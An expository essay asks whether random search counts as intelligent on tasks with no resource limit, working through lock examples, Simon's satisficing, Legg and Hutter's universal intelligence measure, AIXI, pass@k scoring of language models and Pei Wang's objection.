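# Whether random search counts as intelligent when a task sets no resource limit

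## The question and the terms it uses

Random search means trying options at random until one works. Computer scientists use it as a baseline for better methods, and people use it when they have a bunch of unlabelled keys. Hardly anyone would call it intelligent, but it seems to qualify under a common definition of intelligence as success in reaching a goal.

Suppose an agent counts as intelligent at a task when it reaches a satisfactory decision, and the task sets no limit on time, attempts or computation. A procedure that keeps drawing at random will eventually reach a satisfactory decision, provided that one exists and the draws can hit it. Random search therefore meets the definition as fully as an expert who finds the answer at once. One can either accept that result or look for what the definition left out.

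### Terms

A *task* is a set of possible decisions and a standard for which of them are good enough. A decision can be a chess move, an asking price, a proof or a number to dial. A *satisfactory decision* is one that meets the standard, even if a better one exists. The standard may be so strict that one decision in a trillion meets it, or so loose that half of them do.

A *resource limit* is either a bound on what an agent may use to reach a decision, such as time, attempts, computation, memory or energy, or a penalty that grows with use. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong codes sets a bound on attempts. A locksmith who bills by the hour sets a penalty on time, because the customer can always buy another hour, but each one makes the open door a worse bargain. An *unlimited task* has neither a bound nor a penalty, so a decision meets the task's standard equally well however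 much of any resource the agent used. This definition concerns only the standard, so an answer that arrives after a billion years is as good as one that arrives this afternoon, even if nobody could wait for it.

*Random search* means drawing decisions at random until one proves satisfactory. The searcher keeps no record of failures, so it may try the same bad decision twice. *Exhaustive search* means trying every possible decision once, in a fixed order. People often call both methods "brute force", but exhaustive search needs at least a counter to keep its place, and it is certain to finish if the set of decisions is finite. Random search needs no counter, but no number of attempts guarantees success.

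Both need a *checker*, which is whatever shows the searcher that a decision is satisfactory. Without one, a random searcher would draw the right decision and keep searching. For a safe, the checker is the door, which opens or stays shut. For a proof in logic, it is the rules of inference, applied line by line. For someone selling a house, it may be just a price the seller has in mind.

### A lock with six dials

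A lock has six dials, each with the digits 0 to 9, and only one of the 10⁶ (1,000,000) possible codes opens it. A random searcher sets all six dials at random and pulls the handle, repeating this until the lock opens. Another person, the listener, has noticed that each dial clicks when it reaches its correct digit. The listener turns the first dial one position at a time until it clicks, leaves it there, and does the same with each remaining dial. Each code the random searcher tries counts as one attempt, as does each dial position the listener tries.

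Each random draw has one chance in a million of opening the lock, so random search needs 1,000,000 attempts on average. The listener is equally likely to find a dial's correct digit on the first attempt, the second, and so on up to the tenth, so one dial takes (1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5 attempts on average and six dials take 33. An exhaustive searcher who starts at 000000 and counts upwards needs an average number of attempts between these two, though much nearer to the random searcher's.

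| Searcher | Average attempts | Most attempts possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1,000,000 | no maximum |
| Exhaustive search | about 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Listener | 33 | 60 |

Counting attempts favors random search. A new random code changes more than five of the six dials on average, while the listener moves only one dial per attempt, so counting dial movements instead would widen the gap more than fivefold.

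This lock is a smaller version of a safe that the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) and credited to D. P. Simon. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. Opening it by blind trial and error would take fifty billion billion tries on average, while a searcher who could hear clicks would need about five hundred. (The first figure is half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities because Simon assumed that the blind searcher never repeats a setting. With repeats allowed, it doubles.) Simon used the safe to argue that a selective search always relies on information from the environment, which the searcher gains either during the search or from earlier problems of the same sort. In the six-dial case, a click gives the listener information about one digit while the other five are still wrong. The random searcher has the same faulty lock but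 doesn't use the clicks.

If the task is unlimited, though, both of them open the door, and an open door is all that the standard requires.

### Good enough and best

Simon also gave the idea of stopping at the first satisfactory decision its modern form. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he sought to replace the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows all the options, ranks all their outcomes and computes which is best. He found no evidence that people do such computations in choices of any complexity. In his alternative, the decision maker classes outcomes as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, considers the options one at a time, and chooses the first that is satisfactory. He later called this *satisficing*. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) restated the rule as forming an aspiration about how good an alternative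 to look for, then ending the search on finding one that meets it.

One of Simon's examples from 1955 is the sale of a house, in which the seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. Simon himself raised the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet any sensible person would rather have $25,000. Part of his reply was that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must take or refuse each before seeing the next. To set the ideal acceptance price, the seller would need to know almost everything about the chances of every future offer. Real sellers start high and adjust as offers come in. In another of his examples, a chess player who sees a forced checkmate plays it without worrying whether some other move also forces mate. When Simon tried this kind of search on two middle-game positions, he needed to examine fewer than a hundred lines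 of play in each, out of roughly 10²⁴ legal ones.

Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, broke satisficing into a sequential search, an aspiration level and a rule for stopping at the first option that reaches that level. Random search with a checker has all three. It is the crudest kind of satisficer because it looks at the options in no particular order and learns nothing from the ones it rejects.

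The puzzle differs from Simon's original theory in two ways. In his theory, the aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a frustrated searcher becomes content with less. A task in the sense used here has a fixed standard. The lock will not open for five correct digits out of six, however long the searcher has been trying. The second difference is more fundamental. Simon recommended satisficing because real decision makers have limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate, and it let them reach good enough decisions with reasonable effort. The puzzle keeps his stopping rule but sets no resource limit, so his reason for the rule no longer applies.

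The puzzle concerns a "good enough" decision rather than the best one, even though resources are unlimited, because a random searcher can recognise a good enough decision but usually cannot know that it has found the best. Suppose that every code opened the safe and each paid out a different sum of money. A searcher who wants at least $500 knows when to stop, but one who wants the largest sum cannot tell whether $900 is the most available, because codes that have not come up may pay more. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) makes the same point with numbered balls, where one would have to draw at random for ever to be certain of finding the highest number.

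In some cases, a searcher can tell that it has found the best decision. One that tries every option in a finite set and records the best so far can identify the best decision at the end. The best decision can also sometimes be recognised without comparing it with others, as with full marks on a test. "Best" is then just a very strict standard that can be checked, and the puzzle applies to it as it does to any other standard. Where no such check exists, random search may draw the best decision without being able to stop there, so the claim that it succeeds is much weaker.

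### Typing monkeys and the British Museum

The idea that blind chance might produce something that looks like the work of a mind is ancient. Cicero rejected it, doubting that letters thrown on the ground would ever form a single verse of the poet Ennius. In *La mécanique statique et l'irréversibilité*, the French mathematician Émile Borel (1913) imagined a million monkeys typing at random for ten hours a day. He used them to illustrate extreme improbability in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of heat and gases from the chance motions of molecules. The monkeys were more likely to type exact copies of all the books in the world's richest libraries than a gas was to break the laws of statistical mechanics, even briefly. The physicist Arthur Eddington reused the image in 1928, with an army of monkeys and the books of the British Museum.

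Borel used the typing monkeys to illustrate something that never happens, but popular retellings give them unlimited time and conclude that it must. *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys* (2025) covers both ideas: any event with a probability above zero is bound to occur if the trials continue forever, but even an "educated" monkey, which does better than an ordinary one, would need some 10^42,277 years to produce all of *Hamlet*. The puzzle about random search rests on the first statement, whereas Borel was interested in something much closer to the second. The puzzle also requires a way to recognize success, which the monkeys lack. They would type straight past the end of *Hamlet*, and only a reader who already knows the play could tell them to stop.

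Blind search entered the study of problem solving in the 1950s as a baseline for other methods. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) reported on the Logic Theorist, a computer program that looks for proofs in elementary symbolic logic using rules of thumb like those people use. They compared it with a procedure that has no rules of thumb, but generates proofs blindly and checks whether each one ends in the desired theorem. They named this procedure the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys at typewriters could eventually reproduce the museum's books. It is strictly a form of exhaustive search rather than random search, since it works through the possible proofs in a systematic order. But it shares the feature of random search that matters here, which is that it uses the goal only to check each attempt and not to choose the next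 one.

Newell and colleagues estimated that exhaustive search would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes. This makes the Logic Theorist better only if time matters. The researchers gave it the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It proved 38, about half of them in less than a minute each, and failed on the other 14. All 52 have proofs, so the British Museum algorithm, which searches exhaustively, would find every one if it ran without limit, and would score higher than the Logic Theorist if only successes counted.

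### Three answers

Whether random search counts as intelligent depends on how intelligence is defined, and definitions differ. Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. Their own is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", and they also list Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems". Neither definition refers to the resources the agent uses. If success is enough, random search counts as intelligent on a task with no resource limit, and its slowness counts against it only where the task makes speed matter.

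The same collection includes definitions that make limits part of intelligence. Ray Kurzweil's definition requires the best use of limited resources, including time. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum define intelligence as rapidly finding an adequate solution in what appears to be an immense space of possibilities, and Pei Wang defines it as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. On this view, a task without limits cannot show intelligence in either the listener or the random searcher. The disagreement is unresolved, and *A General Theory of Intelligence* disputes Legg and Hutter's claim that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used.

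One can also hold that the procedure alone determines whether a search is intelligent, regardless of the result or the resources used. A lucky draw distinguishes this answer from the others. Once in a million times, a random searcher opens the six-dial lock on the first attempt, while the listener always needs at least six attempts. On this view, the searcher still did nothing intelligent.

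## The argument that random search qualifies

The argument for calling random search intelligent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent is intelligent at a task if it reaches a satisfactory decision.
2. An unlimited task accepts a satisfactory decision however late it comes and however much it cost to reach.
3. Random search reaches a satisfactory decision with probability one.
4. Therefore, random search is intelligent at an unlimited task.

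Premise 3 is that, under certain conditions, random search succeeds as dependably as the listener does, not just through a lucky first draw. Premise 2 makes the obvious difference between them, how long they take, irrelevant. Premise 1 is the only premise that contains the word "intelligent", so anyone who accepts the other two but rejects the conclusion has to find fault with premise 1.

### Why random search succeeds with probability one

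Let p be the chance that a single draw is satisfactory. The draw fails with probability 1 − p. Because the searcher draws afresh each time, n draws in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success within n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is above zero, (1 − p)^n shrinks towards zero as n grows. The chance of success therefore tends to 1, however small p is.

For the six-dial lock, p is one in a million. The chance that random search has opened it is about 10% after 100,000 attempts, 63% after a million and 99% after about 4.6 million.

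"Probability one" is slightly weaker than "certain". *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) illustrates this with a program that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. An endless run of tails is possible but has probability zero, so the program stops with probability one. Random search could likewise try wrong codes forever, but the probability of that is also zero.

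The average wait, m, follows from the searcher's lack of memory. The searcher always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p that attempt fails and the average remaining wait is still m. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p, or a million attempts for the lock. A searcher that has already failed two million times still needs a million more attempts on average.

The value of p depends on the searcher as well as the task. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) derives the same average for an agent that draws from a "reference set", which excludes options the agent already knows are useless or cannot reach. Someone who knows the lock's first digit draws from 100,000 codes instead of a million and needs a tenth as many draws on average. The paper measures the difficulty of a decision by the logarithm of the average number of draws, so each further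 digit the searcher knows lowers the difficulty by the same amount. Premise 3 holds whether the searcher knows five digits or none.

### Conditions the argument needs

Premise 3 can fail if the chance of success falls toward zero as the search continues, the checker is unreliable, failed attempts do harm, or the target changes. If delay makes the outcome worse, the task has a resource limit and premise 2 does not apply.

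The chance of success is zero from the start if no code opens the lock, or if the sixth dial is set wrong and the searcher never turns it. If no code works, an exhaustive searcher would discover this, but a random searcher would keep drawing forever. Simon's decision makers would lower their aspirations, but the searcher can't do that because a task's standard is fixed.

The chance of success can also start above zero and shrink with each attempt. Suppose a lock begins with one dial and gains another after every wrong code. The chance is 1/10 on the first attempt, 1/100 on the second, 1/1,000 on the third, and so on. A random searcher who never stops has only about an 11% chance of opening it. In general, success has probability one if the chances on successive attempts add up to infinity. If the total is finite and no single attempt is certain to work, the search may never succeed.

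A searcher that learns can lose the guarantee of eventually finding a solution. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, check them and retrain on the ones that pass. Retraining makes the accepted candidates more likely to come up again. If an early find keeps its advantage, the chance of drawing a particular undiscovered candidate falls exponentially, and the system may never find it. The guarantee returns if each new version of the system stays tied to a fixed starting distribution. Plain random search avoids this problem because it doesn't learn, so its draws never narrow.

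A checker can make two kinds of mistake, and only one of them undermines the argument. If the handle sticks half the time when the code is right, the searcher just needs twice as many attempts on average. Wrongly accepting a bad code is worse, because the searcher stops there. Suppose that the searcher can't test the handle and relies on a green lamp, which always lights for the correct code but also lights for one wrong code in a thousand. Among the million codes, about a thousand light the lamp falsely and one lights it truly. When the searcher stops, it has the right code only about once in a thousand searches. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. If a is the chance that a draw is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then the chance of ending with a right answer within n attempts is

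(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ].

This levels off at a/s instead of 1, and more attempts cannot raise it further.

When the checker is unreliable, unlimited attempts also no longer make all searchers equal. With the same lamp, a searcher whose draws are right half the time ends with the right code in about 999 searches out of 1,000. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this kind of gap between language models that wrote short programs. They ran a much larger set of tests on programs that had passed a standard set. The weaker models' programs failed the larger set more often, and many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each faulty program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even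 though they counted no cost for computation. A proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, so premise 3 is safe for proofs but not for programs that have passed only a few tests.

Failed attempts do harm on an iPhone, where a six-digit passcode has a million possibilities, like the lock. According to Apple's *Passcodes and passwords*, each attempt takes about 80 milliseconds, so random search at that speed would need about 22 hours on average. Apple prevents this with delays after wrong codes, which start at one minute after the fourth and reach eight hours after the ninth. After the tenth, the phone locks until someone connects it to a computer. If the owner has turned on Erase Data, ten consecutive wrong codes wipe the phone. Ten random codes have only one chance in 100,000 of including the right one.

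The reasoning behind premise 3 applies to disasters too. If every wrong code has a one in a thousand chance of destroying what is in the safe, a random searcher will almost always destroy it before finding the code. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents that learn by trial and error. If an agent explores enough to end up acting optimally in any computable environment, and its true environment doesn't offer near-perfect rewards for ever, then any given event will, with probability one, either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. The agent is therefore eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. Much of the field avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake, an assumption that unlimited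 random trials in the world also need.

Random search can still work when the target moves. If the lock switches to a new random code after each attempt, a random draw still has one chance in a million, while exhaustive search is no longer guaranteed to succeed within a million attempts. Ortega and colleagues count this as an advantage of random order, since an opponent can rearrange the options to defeat any fixed order. Random search fails if the opponent sees each draw before moving the code, or if the target disappears, as a job vacancy does when someone else is hired. It can also fail if opportunities become rarer as the searcher explores less often. Cohen and colleagues mention an agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t, in an environment where the events it needs to observe come further and further apart. If these events come at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent has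 about a 29% chance of missing all of them.

Finally, there must be no penalty for delay. Suppose that opening the lock is worth $500, each attempt takes a second and each hour of searching costs $2. Random search takes 278 hours on average, which costs about $556. The listener takes 33 seconds, which costs less than two cents. Random search would still open the lock with probability one, but it would lose about $56 on average.

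### A lock that always opens after an infinite average wait

Even when random search is sure to succeed, its average wait can be infinite. Toss a coin until it lands heads, then build a lock with as many dials as there were tosses. The lock has one dial with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and L dials with probability 2⁻ᴸ. Whatever number comes up is finite, so random search opens the lock with probability one. A lock with L dials takes 10ᴸ attempts on average. To get the overall average, multiply each of these waits by its probability and add up the results:

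½ × 10 + ¼ × 100 + ⅛ × 1,000 + … = 5 + 25 + 125 + …

Most searches are short, but the average search time is infinite. Each extra dial makes a lock half as common and multiplies the time needed to open it by ten, so the terms in the average are the powers of five, and the rare locks with many dials dominate their sum.

| Lock | Half of searches succeed within | 99% succeed within | Average attempts |
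|---|---|---|---|
| Six dials | about 693,000 | about 4.6 million | 1 million |
| Dials set by coin tosses | 22 | about 11 million | infinite |

Exhaustive search also needs infinitely many attempts on average, because avoiding repeats only about halves the expected number for each lock. The listener averages 5.5 attempts per dial, and the coin produces two dials on average, so the listener averages only 11 attempts in total.

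In *Weakest Precondition Reasoning for Expected Run-Times of Probabilistic Programs* (2016), Kaminski, Katoen and colleagues found the same pattern in a program of two short loops. The first loop tosses a coin until it lands heads, doubling a number with each toss, and the second counts down from that number to zero. Each loop alone has a finite average running time. When the second follows the first, the program still stops with probability one, but its average running time is infinite. Computer scientists therefore distinguish "almost-sure termination", which means stopping with probability one, from "positive almost-sure termination", which also requires a finite average running time. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana give the example of a random walk with equally likely steps in either direction, which has only the weaker property.

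A decision that comes only "eventually" is satisfactory by the definition of an unlimited task. The lock opens after some finite number of attempts, and any finite number is acceptable. Requiring a finite average would place a limit on attempts, however generous, and so change the task. An infinite average doesn't make the guarantee meaningless, because for any probability below one, some finite number of attempts is enough to open the lock with that probability. In the table, 11 million attempts are enough for 99%.

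One reason to hesitate is that no amount of failure could refute a promise of eventual success, so the promise is useless for deciding when to give up. Avestimehr and colleagues similarly warn that their own guarantee implies no practical discovery time.

The other reason is that even a tiny price per attempt may change the verdict. On the six-dial lock, random search at a hundredth of a cent per attempt costs $100 on average, which is worth paying for a $500 prize. On the lock built by coin tosses, a searcher committed to continuing until it opens faces an infinite average cost, even at a billionth of a cent per attempt. For a task like this, eventual success is good enough only if attempts are completely free, so treating a very cheap resource as free changes the answer.

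### Searching in the head and in the world

Instead of trying codes on the lock itself, a random searcher could search internally, using a model of the task. Ortega and colleagues treat deliberation in general as this kind of search, which turns an agent's initial tendencies to choose one option or another into its final ones. Someone with an accurate drawing of the lock's mechanism could test random codes on paper until one worked, then dial that code. The failures on paper would do no harm, even if the real lock destroyed its contents after a single mistake. An onlooker would see a long pause and then the correct code on the first attempt. An expert's performance would look the same apart from the pause, which doesn't matter when the task sets no resource limit.

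However, the paper search depends on the drawing. If an error in the drawing makes some bad codes seem to work, it has the same effect as the faulty lamp, and further search won't help. A critic could also say that any intelligence is in the drawing, since someone had to understand the lock to produce it. Searching on the real lock needs no drawing and has a far better check, because a door that looks open is open, but failed attempts can have consequences. The argument is strongest for arithmetic and formal proof, where the searcher can check each attempt reliably without acting on the world and the right answer doesn't change.

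Near the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing considered how to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One could count up from 51 or draw numbers at random. He argued that repeated draws matter little if there are several solutions, while a systematic search may have to go through a huge range that contains none. Counting is faster in this example because the only solution is 81, which it reaches on the 31st attempt, while random drawing takes about 150 attempts on average. But Turing regarded learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies a teacher, and he thought the random method was probably better for it because there are probably many solutions.

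Yet a page earlier, Turing suggested that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the strict discipline of computation, in a way that "does not give rise to random behaviour". The two remarks are compatible if chance helps the machine find a way of behaving but doesn't govern how it behaves afterwards. Turing also saw that trials in the world can hurt the learner, as they would a child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing and was hit for every wrong guess.

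### Which premise to reject

The same argument arises in testing language models. A common score, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of a model's k attempts is right. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, note that this score tends to 1 as k grows if the model has some chance of being right on every problem, by the same formula as for the lock. On one set of probability problems, whose answers took only 30 different values, a model without special training reached a perfect score with 8,192 attempts per problem. Dragoi and colleagues conclude that the score "confounds true capability with random chance". They propose counting a problem as solved only if at least a chosen share of the attempts are right. On a harder version of the problems, the model without special training beat specially trained ones when it had many attempts, but its score fell sharply when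 the required share was only 2.5%.

Other researchers keep pass@k but restrict its use. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out pure multiple-choice tests, where repeated guessing inflates the score. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts, because more would give flawed reasoning too many chances to reach a right answer by luck. All of them accept premise 3 but refuse to treat eventual success as a measure of ability. This is a choice about what makes a useful test, so it doesn't prove premise 1 false, but it shows that people who need to compare real systems find that premise unhelpful.

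People who make limited resources part of intelligence reject premise 1, though they can accept that random search always opens the lock and that this meets the task's requirements. People who judge intelligence by the procedure used also reject premise 1, but adding a deadline wouldn't satisfy them, because a random searcher could meet the deadline by luck.

One can also accept every premise and doubt that the conclusion matters. If real tasks almost always penalize using more time or attempts, premise 2 applies to almost none of them. Premise 1 sets only a minimum standard, which exhaustive search also meets on any finite set of decisions, so two agents can both meet it while one is far more intelligent than the other.

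People who judge intelligence by success alone accept the whole argument wherever its conditions hold. Legg and Hutter come closest to this position. *A General Theory of Intelligence* quotes them as saying that adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong".

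## The view that success is all that counts

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the most detailed case for judging an agent by what it achieves, regardless of the resources it uses. They started from ten definitions of human intelligence by psychologists, most of which describe someone trying to succeed at something in an environment where not every situation can be foreseen. They condensed these features into their own definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They left out reasoning, planning and learning because they regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and a machine might achieve the same effect through capacities that humans lack. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this definition among the closest to a consensus.

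### From a definition to a formula

In Legg and Hutter's model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Each environment has its own rule for what earns reward, so the model covers chess, mazes and locks.

Legg and Hutter then had to decide how to compare early rewards with late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds an action worth 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 on every turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual remedy is to discount future rewards by a fixed percentage per turn. They rejected it because any fixed percentage sets a horizon, and some tasks need a longer one. Instead, they admitted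 only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Each environment then determines how much timing matters, so some give less reward for late success and others give the same reward whenever it comes.

The formula adds up an agent's results across all these environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Legg and Hutter could not weight infinitely many environments equally, so they followed Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that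 fits the facts.

V is an expected reward, so one lucky outcome does not raise it. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets the note by answering "Yes" and loses it by answering "No". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is answering "Yes", but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who has not spotted the pattern may say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard "Yes" as the intelligent answer because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

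### Why leave resources out

Legg and Hutter consider a clause about resources unnecessary if limits on computation are unavoidable, because every agent already works under them. If the limits are avoidable, they consider the clause wrong, because someone might discover a vastly more powerful way of computing, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

Their other example is a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a human. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter describe getting the most intelligence from each unit of computation as a key goal of AI research, but they treat this efficiency as separate from intelligence, much as a car's fuel consumption is separate from its top speed.

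The example of the powerful computer supports counting random search as intelligent better than the example of the rat does. If such a computer ran random search with a reliable checker and solved every problem anyone brought to it within a second, its users would have the same reasons to call it intelligent as they would for any other machine with those results. The rat presumably solves problems about as fast as a person does, so that example shows that people don't divide ability by brain size. It doesn't show what they would think of a rat that needed a billion years for each answer, and random search on a hard task is more like that rat.

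### What the formula gives random search

The six-dial lock can serve as an environment in the formula. The table shows the expected reward for random search and for the listener under four reward rules.

| Reward for opening the lock | Random search | Listener |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, whenever it opens | 1 | 1 |
| 1 unit on the first attempt, shrinking by 1% with each further attempt | 0.0001 | 0.73 |
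| 1 unit within 60 attempts, then nothing | 0.00006 | 1 |
| 1 unit within 6 attempts, then nothing | 0.000006 | 0.000001 |

Under the first rule, the lock is an unlimited task and the two searchers tie. Under the second and third, their values differ by factors of thousands. The fourth rule favours random search, because the listener must guess all six digits correctly on the first try, while the random searcher gets six chances at the whole code. Exhaustive search gets the same values as random search in all four rows, to the precision shown.

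Legg and Hutter noticed the problem of blind search themselves. They wrote that solving a problem in the very long run "might not require much intelligence at all", since trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as possible within the constraints of the problem. The formula only partly reflects this, because it rewards speed only where the environment does, and random search gets the maximum score on the first lock. This doesn't help random search overtake the listener, because the listener's score rises by the same amount.

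Legg and Hutter expect an agent that acts at random to score lower over all environments than any agent that isn't actively trying to fail. The random agent can't exploit even the simplest regularity. In one of their examples, an agent has two actions and earns a reward each turn it switches from one to the other. An agent that always switches earns every reward, while a random one earns half on average. They argue that even a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards, and usually repeats the best, beats the random agent in almost every environment.

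The random agent is slightly worse than random search, which has a checker and can keep a code that works. If the lock gave a reward every time it opened, random search would need a million attempts on average for the first reward and one for each later reward, while the random agent would need an average of a million for each.

Legg and Hutter's definition is not quite premise 1, that an agent is intelligent at a task if it reaches a satisfactory decision, because they measure intelligence over a whole range of environments. The chess computer Deep Blue was superb at chess, but they give it a very low score because it could do nothing else. A defender of their view can likewise say that random search succeeds completely at a task with no resource limit, but that this success adds only a little to its score, which stays low.

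### How much the weights matter

How far random search falls behind depends partly on the weights. A program for a lock that opens at 000000 can be very short. A program for a lock whose code has no pattern needs about 20 more bits to store the code, so that lock gets about a millionth of the first lock's weight. An exhaustive searcher that starts at 000000 opens the first lock at once. Random search needs a million attempts on average for either lock, so the weighting doesn't help it.

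The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the link between intelligence and success across many environments but reject these weights. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely, and they point out that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature. They start from decision theory's rule against *dominated* actions. An action is dominated if some alternative does at least as well in every possible environment and better in at least one.

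This rule can rank the two searchers without any weights over the first three locks in the table. On those locks, the listener always does at least as well as random search and sometimes does much better, so it dominates random search. It no longer does so when the fourth lock is included. Ranking the listener higher across all four locks therefore requires a judgement about which environments count, namely that locks allowing only six attempts matter less than the others. That judgement is easy to accept.

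The weights also depend on the reference machine, Legg and Hutter's term for the programming language used to measure program length. They acknowledged that changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents, though they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex.

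Hutter returned to the problem with Jan Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They observed that a very low score is as hard to get as a very high one, because inverting the rewards turns the best agent into the worst. For example, someone could keep the lock shut forever by listening for each click and always turning the dial past it, which takes the same skill as opening it. Leike and Hutter therefore consider symmetric weights natural, and these give random action a score of exactly 1/2. On this scale, random search shows no skill at either succeeding or failing, and an agent that scores lower uses its knowledge to fail.

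### Free thinking and AIXI

Legg and Hutter define an agent by the action it takes, or the odds of each action, after any given history, regardless of how it arrives at the action. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) points out that two agents that act identically therefore get the same score, even if one needs infinitely more computation and could never act in practice. If a lock's reward shrinks with each failed attempt, a random searcher loses reward by trying combinations on the lock itself. If it has an accurate model of the lock, it can simulate a million attempts without reducing the reward.

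A lock's code could be the six digits of π that follow its 10^100th decimal place. The program for this lock is short, so it has a high weight. No real computer could work out those digits by any known method, so a real machine would do better to try codes at random. But an agent that simply dials the right code earns the full reward, and the formula doesn't measure how the agent could have known it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that even an environment with a short description can require extensive computation to predict.

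The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. It chooses each action in the following way:

1. It considers every program that could be producing its environment and rules out those that conflict with what it has observed.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight that halves with every bit of length.
3. For each action open to it, it works out the total reward to expect under all these programs, assuming that it also chooses well later on.
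4. It takes the action with the highest expected total, observes the result and starts again.

AIXI is thus a kind of exhaustive search through hypotheses and futures. The formula doesn't count the computation this search takes, so it ranks the most thorough searcher as the most intelligent agent. But AIXI still has to interact with the world to learn about it. If a lock has a randomly chosen code and makes no clicks, no agent, including AIXI, can open it in fewer than about 500,000 attempts on average.

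Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case. Legg and Hutter add that even if one could, the expected rewards would be infeasible to work out. In *Marcus Hutter*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter said that AIXI takes infinite time to produce one action while the world carries on. He calls it optimal only on the assumption that an oracle supplies each answer within its reaction time. A machine that tried to run AIXI would never touch the first dial, so random search would open the door first.

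Real agents have limits, but a test that waits for each answer won't reveal them, which weakens the claim that a resource clause is superfluous. Schaul and colleagues would rather let the environment keep running while the agent thinks, and treat each moment of delay as a turn on which the agent passed. Slow thinking then reduces reward wherever delay matters, so the definition needs no separate clause about computation because the environment imposes the limits.

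### Wang's objection and the replies to it

Pei Wang replies to Legg and Hutter in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. He accepts that every theory idealises and leaves out details, but argues that a theory loses much of its relevance if it leaves out a defining feature of its subject. He regards limited resources as a defining feature of intelligence. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) similarly rejects universal intelligence as an abstract algorithm because any physical agent has finite memory, computation and bandwidth.

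Wang also doubts that AIXI is a suitable standard for judging practical systems. He argues that systems with limited resources have fundamentally different properties from systems with unlimited resources, and need not become more like them as their resources grow. For example, trying every code on the lock works as well as listening to it when attempts are unlimited, but a listener who gets more time doesn't become an exhaustive searcher.

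Wang also accepts the result that Legg and Hutter find odd. He thinks that once a system has enough knowledge and resources for a problem, "computation" describes what it does and "intelligence" adds little. He considers it fair that people stop calling a problem an AI problem after someone has solved it. By this reasoning, neither random search nor the listener needs intelligence to open a lock with no resource limit once its method is known to work.

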